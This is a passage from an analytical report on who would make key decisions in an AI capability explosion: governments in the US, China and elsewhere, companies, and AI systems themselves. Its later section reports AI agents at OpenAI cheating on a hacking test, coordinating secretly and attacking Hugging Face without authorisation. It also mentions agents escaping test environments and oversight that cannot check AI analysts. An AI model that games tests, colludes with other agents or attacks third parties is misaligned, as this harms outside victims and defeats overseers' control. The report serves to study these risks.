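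This scheme could easily miss the start of a capability explosion. The NSA's threshold is based on a classified test of hacking ability, not AI research ability, although a model that is good at one will often be good at the other. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, so if a company used a model internally for three months before sharing it with partners, officials might first see it after two months of use. If the company never shared the model, the scheme would set no deadline for showing it to anyone.

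California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering internal deployment. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. A company that doubled the speed of its research by handing it to AI systems would not have to report the change unless the company itself connected it to such a risk. Quarterly summaries would also go out of date quickly in a capability explosion.

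New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. But the deadline applies only after an incident, and a company might hand most of its research to a new model without one.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the incident, and must deliver a report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the European market. The underlying AI Act generally does not count a model as on the market while a company uses it only for its own internal processes. The reports go to the European Commission, not to the US government.

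Officials also hear things informally. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model to the government for about a month before launch, and Sam Altman had meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Worried employees and rival companies can warn officials too, though whether that would be wise depends on how officials would respond. Nearly all of these channels only work if someone with inside knowledge speaks up. Until then, the company decides by default because nobody in government knows there is a decision to make.

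### Would the state step in?

One reason to expect the US government to step in is that it could take control of advanced AI by force, without having built it, because the people and the data centres are on its territory. It could begin by sending a couple of officials to ask a company, unofficially, to let them follow its progress, and demand more as the systems improved. National security officials spend their careers watching for changes in the balance of power, and years of visible progress give them plenty of warning, even if politicians are slow to understand what is happening. A company that moved abroad to escape would be subject to another government instead. In a serious enough crisis, governments tend to find existing laws that give them the powers they need, or pass new ones.

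Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a similar argument. It ranks a private company as the least likely candidate to dominate the world after building the first AI system with general human-level abilities. The company's government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control by force or the threat of it. If a private project did come first, Forethought expects the government to intervene and end up running a project set up hastily and without other countries.

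The argument that the government could take over by force depends on officials noticing what is happening before AI shifts the balance of power, and a software explosion inside one company could leave them only months. Earlier attempts to control technology also had mixed results. The US government did a lot to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and had some success with missiles, but it failed to keep strong cryptography to itself. AI models are like cryptography in that anyone can copy them, although running the best ones still takes an enormous number of chips.

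People within the government would also have to agree on taking the decisions over. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May, with AI executives invited to the ceremony (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority and "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". Sacks had no formal power over the order, but if BGR's account is right, he had enough effective power to delay it by 12 days.

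The government may also need the companies' help. Officials who took over a data centre would still need people who could run the models, and those people might refuse. In 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days after most of the staff threatened to quit. If AI systems could do the researchers' jobs, officials might depend less on staff, but they would then need those systems to obey them.

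### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Five disputes and initiatives of 2026 show how these arguments apply in practice. The first began in February, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, without the company's restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei refused. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead designated the company a supply chain risk. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

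The designation relied on procurement law, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found it was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company that builds restrictions into its model might add more. The dissenting judge replied that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds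 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon could therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it could not make Anthropic change the model. Other parts of the government kept buying. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that any agency with the relevant security requirements could use a newer Claude model, and that Anthropic was preparing others for classified networks. Anthropic kept the decision about whom its models obey, but lost business as a result. A company with fewer other customers might have given in. The appeals court ruled about seven months after the dispute began, which is far too slow for courts to settle a similar dispute during an explosion.

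### Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. By midnight neither model was available anywhere, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

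Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, prompted the order by finding a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a minor flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. That makes the order look disproportionate, although the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from that conclusion. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

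Very few officials had to agree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, and Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed it because the law did not require them to. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call, after a newspaper reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

The legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to say that a company exports a model by answering the prompts of a user who never sees the weights or the code. Another firm, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June, but Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The government's formal power was enough to decide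 the matter, even though it might not have survived in court.

To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised government testers earlier access to important models, along with staff and computing power. The German broadcaster DW reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the end of the restrictions to commitments from the company. He then said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The president's order, issued four weeks earlier, had stated that it created no power to approve models in advance.

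While Anthropic's models were still offline, the government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began the release on 26 June with about 20 companies, though it said it did not like releasing models this way. The government dropped the limits by 8 July, after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI was probably more willing to agree because its main rival had just lost two models overnight.

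These two cases are the best evidence for soft nationalisation. Within a month, the government had controlled the release of leading models from two companies without owning either company or passing a new law. But both interventions concerned access to the models, not research. American staff at Anthropic could lawfully have kept using Fable to build its successor, and the request to OpenAI did not cover the company's own use of GPT-5.6. In an explosion, such restrictions could speed up research, since a company that cannot sell access to a model has more chips free to run it internally.

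### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted AI executives at a White House lunch that ended with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista, Sundar Pichai, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed it. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do. It contains no penalties or deadlines, so nobody had formal power under it and each company decides whether to comply.

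Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's AI work and its dealings with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The force has no budget or legal authority of its own.

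The force's members do have authority in their other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Ferguson's commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. In a crisis, the force might matter mainly as a list of people the president would call. Trump can change that list whenever he likes, and he has ruled out federal regulation that would give any of them standing power over AI development.

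### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state acted on its own while the federal government was relying on voluntary agreements. The state's formal power is to ask a court for a remedy, so OpenAI has to answer the suit but does not have to change anything unless a judge orders it to or the two sides settle.

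The suit came four months after the break-in, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A state can make carelessness expensive, and that prospect may influence companies in advance. But unless a judge grants an emergency order, a state is unlikely to decide whether a particular model is given more of the research next week.

### The NSA and cryptography

The NSA's dealings with AI companies in autumn 2026 come closest to government control of research itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had told the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematical problems that could threaten encryption. At the Trump administration's request, the NSA then asked the companies to pause that work, according to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish summary of Axios reporting. The New York Times reported that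 the agency also wanted to limit any further research to a small team working closely with it, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

Accounts differ on who complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that all three companies paused, Anthropic from October and Google in November. But OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Gulf News, in *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*, took this as apparent confirmation that they were still running tests. Both accounts could be true if the companies had stopped most of the work but let a small team continue. All three probably did largely what the agency asked, since the Reuters account is more specific.

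The NSA has no general legal power to stop private research, and no public order compelled the companies to agree. The agency is now considering firmer rules, under which people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry would need security clearances and the NSA would see important findings first. In effect, this would apply the methods of classification to research the companies started and funded themselves.

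The agency may already be doing more than this. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens its role to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the Turkish summary, the NSA examines unreleased models more widely than the public knows and sometimes slows their development. If that is accurate, the government has more power over internal research in practice than its published rules suggest. A few intelligence officials would hold much of that power, and neither Congress nor the courts could easily see how they used it.

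But cryptography was an unusually favourable case for the government. The NSA employs many of the country's experts in it, the danger was easy to explain, and the companies had reason to want official help before the flaws became public. They could also set aside one line of research without falling far behind their rivals. Pausing automated AI research would mean stopping the work they expect to decide which of them wins, and the first company to see its research accelerate would have far less reason to tell anyone.

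## Who would decide in China and other countries?

The Chinese Communist Party has authority over the country's ministries, courts and companies, and no one in China has the legal power to overrule it. Its leaders can therefore control an AI company without having to reinterpret old laws. If a capability explosion began in China, or if China had to respond to one in the United States, Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, could make any of the key decisions himself. But he can only decide questions that reach him, and outsiders know little about who would bring them to him or how long that would take.

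### How China makes decisions on AI

Xi heads the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven most senior leaders, who divide the main areas of policy among themselves. Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and chairs the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which steers national research programmes. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the commission above the internet regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says Xi has deliberately balanced the leaders' portfolios instead of putting one of them in charge of AI.

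Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the ministries and agencies below these leaders write almost all of China's binding AI rules. These bodies need political approval from above, but senior leaders rarely deal with the details.

| Who | What they could do in an explosion | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| General secretary | Order or stop anything | Speeches and official summaries of some meetings |
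| Politburo Standing Committee | Give orders within each member's area; advise Xi | Who the members are, but not what they discuss |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Direct state research and money | Very little |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Block a model's public release | Published rules |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency | Coordinate ministries; block sensitive foreign deals | Some decisions, but not how it reaches them |
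| Ministry of Commerce | Block or delay exports | Draft and final rules |
| Security services and military | Warn leaders through their own channels | Almost nothing |
| Companies | Start automated research; delay by not reporting it | Published models and papers |

An order from China's leaders can take weeks to become a plan. Xi gave the Politburo new instructions on AI on 25 April 2025, and the industry ministry met to turn them into a roadmap on 3 June, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, those 39 days would bring more than a year of progress at today's pace. A prohibition can come much faster. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

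Chinese officials might still learn of an explosion late. The Cyberspace Administration tests and registers models that companies offer to the public, so a company that used a model only for its own research could avoid that check. Asia Society finds that no Chinese body both specialises in assessing frontier models and has authority over all the risks, and that Chinese testers do not appear to work as closely with AI companies as the US government's testing centre does. The military has its own groups that look for useful commercial breakthroughs, and it might hear first. Until someone told the leadership, a Chinese company would decide by default, as an American one would. Once the leadership knew, the company would have little hope of resisting for months through the courts, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

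Foreign governments would have trouble working out whom to contact. The party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, but outsiders did not learn that Ding chaired it until state media mentioned it in June 2024, according to Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. The leadership also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced this. Sheehan describes parts of his account as informed speculation. He also points out that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home. The foreign ministry, for instance, can negotiate but cannot give orders to the NDRC or the military. A message from Washington would have to pass through several people before it reached Xi, and each could change or delay it.

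### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal shows how several of these bodies work together, although decisions at the most senior level remain hidden.

Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models since June. The commerce ministry led the talks and the NDRC took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, among others. Companies reportedly warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. No public evidence shows how much the companies influenced the decision.

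The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), other models would need an export licence if they used at least 10^26 calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. By late October, no released Chinese model had reached the calculation threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had passed the parameter threshold.

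The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November, but exporters had to register covered transfers immediately, even those already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that imposed this duty at the draft stage. The ministries could therefore collect information, and probably cause some delay, before they had the final rules needed to refuse a licence.

The draft exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. Moonshot AI published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. So a Chinese company could still give away one of the country's best models three weeks after the announcement. It is unknown whether Moonshot asked officials first.

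An earlier case suggests that the NDRC would make the final decision in a dispute. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The commerce ministry reviewed the sale, but a security review led by the NDRC then forced the companies to reverse it. Asia Society describes the same general pattern, in which the commerce ministry may start a sensitive case and the NDRC can step in. The new draft would let officials block similar deals through export law.

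The draft does not cover what a company does with a model inside China. A company could train a more capable system, hand it most of the research and export nothing. For that decision, the export controls matter less than the party's general power to give orders. The controls could still lead Chinese companies to publish fewer weights, which would make it harder for Americans to tell how far ahead they are.

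### How far behind is China?

Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so outsiders can test them and see when an American model first got similar scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models (those with private weights) on 3 December 2026.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in general ability in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. In July, Zvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the previous Kimi model was probably six months behind and did better on tests than in practical use. A range of three to seven months seems reasonable for public models. In an explosion, the gap between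 the systems that companies use internally would matter most, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

A short US lead gives Beijing more say over an American pause. Suppose US companies stopped improving their models for six months while Chinese companies carried on at their current pace. When the Americans resumed, they would still be six months ahead if their lead had been a year, but about three months behind if it had been 93 days. With the shorter lead, American leaders who insisted on staying ahead could pause for six months only if China slowed down too. Beijing could in effect veto such a pause by doing nothing, although the Americans could still choose to pause and lose the lead.

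How long the Americans could safely pause during an explosion would depend on whether China was having an explosion too. At ten times today's pace, a three-month American lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A Chinese company that had also automated its research might catch up in three months, but one that had not would need two and a half years, which would give the Americans far more time to be careful.

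The American lead in computing power makes the second case more likely. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. With about a seventh as much, Chinese companies could run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. They also seem to depend partly on American releases. Zvi thinks Moonshot trained its model partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, a method called distillation. If so, an American company would also slow its followers by keeping its best model private. The gap in public models therefore probably exaggerates how much say Beijing would have once an American explosion was well under way. It is a better guide to the beginning, when American leaders would be deciding whether they could risk waiting. Theft of the American weights could remove much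 of the lead at any stage.

### Vetoes, delays and voices elsewhere

Other governments may be able to veto one decision but only delay or comment on another. A government that can delay a decision can make it slower or more expensive, while one that can only comment has to try to persuade whoever decides.

The countries in the chip supply chain come closest to having a veto. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korean firms make most of the fast memory they need, and Japanese firms supply essential materials and equipment. If a capability explosion required large numbers of new chips, these countries' governments could stop it by restricting exports.

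But they could only delay a software explosion, which can run on existing chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If deliveries stopped, total capacity would be roughly 37% lower after six months, and about 60% lower after a year, than if that trend had continued. That would be a serious delay, but it would hardly affect the first few weeks. A halt in Taiwan or South Korea would take effect fastest. Stopping sales of Dutch machines would take much longer to matter, because factories can keep making chips for years with the machines they already have.

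These governments would also struggle to defy Washington. American rules have effectively stopped ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling their advanced equipment to Chinese customers, as Geopolitechs notes. Rhodium Group's *All In* observed in 2023 that US policymakers were counting on partner countries to stop resisting eventually. Taiwan also relies on American military support. In a crisis, the supply chain would therefore probably give the United States more power over China before it gave anyone power over the United States. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

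Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict the sale of a general-purpose model in the EU, withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that wanted European customers might change its plans to avoid this. But the act largely does not cover internal use, so the EU could do little more than state its views on an explosion inside an American company.

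Britain's influence comes from its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them. Its staff might be among the first people outside a company to recognise a dangerous model, and their warning could influence the British and American governments. But they could not stop the company from using the model, and the company could end their access.

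Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia host growing numbers of data centres for AI. A host government could cut off the electricity, seize the site or refuse to expand it. Its power over a company depends on how much of the company's computing is there. The United States and China have about 82% of the computing power that Bogaart and colleagues counted, and all other countries share the remaining 18%. An American company could probably move its most important research home, so for now a Gulf ruler could delay the research but probably not stop it. Gulf states also need American permission to import the best American chips, and Washington could respond by refusing it.

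Most other governments can voice their views on the key decisions but cannot make them. In July 2026, Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). Membership may help smaller countries influence international rules, but it does not let them stop a training run in California or Beijing.

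### Could rivals stop a project by threatening it?

Some countries could have more power than their place in the AI industry suggests, because they could attack other countries' AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could deter any state from racing to dominate the world with AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

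*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states have reason to stop a rival's advanced AI project whether it would succeed or fail. If it succeeded, the rival might gain a permanent military advantage over all other states. If it failed because the developers lost control, the resulting AI could endanger everyone. States could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, move on to attacking the power stations and cooling systems that data centres need, and in the extreme case launch missiles at the data centres. A government that expected this response would not attempt the race. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and says that it already describes the position of the major powers.

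If they are right, foreign leaders become decision-makers even when their countries have no frontier AI project. No Russian company is near the frontier, but Russia's president could influence an American company's plans because Russia has skilled hackers and nuclear weapons.

The threat only works if rivals notice the project in time. A nuclear test or a missile base is fairly easy to detect, but a software explosion could happen without changing how a data centre looks from outside. AI companies may be easy to spy on today, as supporters can reply, but tighter security against theft would also hide a project from states that wanted reassurance.

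It would also be hard to know when to act. The use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable, but AI improves in many steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A leader might wait too long, or attack a project that would never have given anyone dominance. The analogy to mutual assured destruction is also weak because that doctrine deters an attack by threatening retaliation, which a country can still carry out after it has been hit. Sabotage has to happen before the other side succeeds, so each country has an incentive to act first.

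An attack might also achieve little. Developers can keep copies of their weights and code in several places and restart elsewhere, so a cyberattack might delay them by only days or weeks. Destroying many data centres would set them back much further, but bombing American territory would risk nuclear war, and American leaders might doubt that anyone would do it. The authors propose making the threat more stable by agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. These measures would take time to negotiate and would require governments to reveal the projects they may most want to keep secret.

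The threat of sabotage may therefore delay a project, but a foreign government could not count on it to stop one. It would probably have the most effect on a large, visible project that took years, and the least on a fast software explosion that began before foreign intelligence services understood what they were seeing.

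## Which decisions would AI systems make or shape?

In a fast software explosion, even a company's leaders might struggle to follow events, because AI systems would be doing most of the work. These systems would have no formal power, since no law gives them the right to decide anything. They could still gain effective power if people handed them decisions, if they acted without permission, or if people relied on their advice without being able to check it. So far, AI systems are taking over everyday research choices while people decide whether to pause or release a model, but the everyday choices can largely determine the bigger ones.

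### Handing over the research

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. These figures are weak evidence of who makes the decisions, since an engineer can plan a program in detail and use a model only to write the code. A better measure is the share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, that share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

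OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

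The best outside evidence comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The investigators found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants, but the investigators saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the investigators had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

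Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave governments and the public dependent on a few people's judgement of how much Anthropic has handed over to AI systems.

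### How small choices add up

Most research consists of small decisions about which experiment to run next, which result to trust and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic tested how well its models make these decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in real research sessions from early 2026, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

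Anthropic chose moments for the test when the researchers had gone wrong, so it does not show that the models have better judgement than researchers. A Claude model may also rate other Claude models too generously. But the improvement within five months suggests that people will soon have less reason to make these choices themselves.

Suppose a company's leaders want to know whether a new model is safe enough to take on more of the research. AI agents think of 1,000 possible tests, run 50, dismiss some strange results as faults in the tests, and describe the three most interesting findings in a report. Each of these choices seems too minor to take to the chief executive, but together they determine which dangers the chief executive hears about. The agents may also have spent weeks building the next model on the assumption that the leaders would approve this one, which makes it harder for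 the leaders to say no.

Junior employees filter information in the same way, but a manager can usually find the person who ran a test and ask about it. That becomes much harder as the number of workers grows. If a company with 5,000 employees ran the equivalent of 20 million researchers, the number that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, each employee would have to supervise 4,000 of them. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic already uses Claude to review proposed changes to its code, and expects human review to delay development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in a race would be tempted to avoid that delay by having people review less.

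Small choices can also weaken a decision that leaders have already made. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved so much of it to other models that the total hardly changed. This was probably sensible, since the restrictions concerned only Astra. But a leader who wanted to slow research as a whole would have to do more than restrict one model, especially if AI agents could find new uses for the chips within minutes.

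### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company deciding that they should. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone, and many had impossible tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 later joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI.

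The agents decided, without authority from anyone, to cheat on the test, pool their discoveries and divide the work. Within a few days, they had set up a crude system of authority that nobody at OpenAI had designed. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, investigators could trace some of the work of nine back to the coordinator. Some agents persuaded others to gather information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. The agents also adopted words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with each other's work.

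The agents then decided to attack another company. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group cheat, and they were generally inclined to help one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

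The agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, because they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a large group of AI systems can make a serious and harmful decision for a trivial reason, but weak evidence that they want power.

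It is less clear how far the agents acted on their own initiative. They may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Released models might behave differently, but internal models would do most of the research in a capability explosion.

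OpenAI's staff kept the formal power to stop the agents at any time, but this was of little use while they did not know they needed to. They had a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage, and the company paused a number of evaluations while it investigated. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents set up their main message board the following evening. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of some outside process, and Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might also keep running on computers outside their developers' control, in which case the developers would no longer have the power to stop them.

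### Advice that leaders cannot check

The three investigators of the attack had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and could read only a small fraction themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI analysts, which searched the records and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say that they had to defer substantially to these analysts. The analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no case in which the analysts had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

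Even so, the investigators could not have done the work in the time available without AI. A chief executive who had to decide within days whether to pause would similarly depend on AI, with less expertise and more at stake. The investigators were looking for errors and published the ones they found, whereas a busy executive might see only a one-page summary.

AI systems could also influence decisions by arguing well. Chan and colleagues count targeted persuasion of key decision-makers among the threats to existing institutions. Officials and executives have some protection because they often have advisers who disagree with each other, many have dealt with lobbyists for years, and they have to defend their decisions afterwards.

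That protection is weaker against bad technical advice. A president may have firm views on taxes but none on whether a particular training run is safe, so an adviser would not have to overcome an existing opinion. Leaders would also ask for this advice, and would have good reason to trust it if earlier advice had been right. Changing one chief executive's mind could be enough to start or stop a project. A misleading choice of facts is probably a greater danger than eloquence. Leaders could reduce that danger by asking models from different companies the same question and having people check a random sample of the underlying evidence, though both take time.

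### Rules written in advance

People make some of the most important decisions about AI behaviour long before a crisis. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, which describe how their models should behave, and each company trains its models to follow its document. If an agent receives a dangerous order when no person is monitoring it, its response depends partly on what its developer decided months earlier when writing that document.

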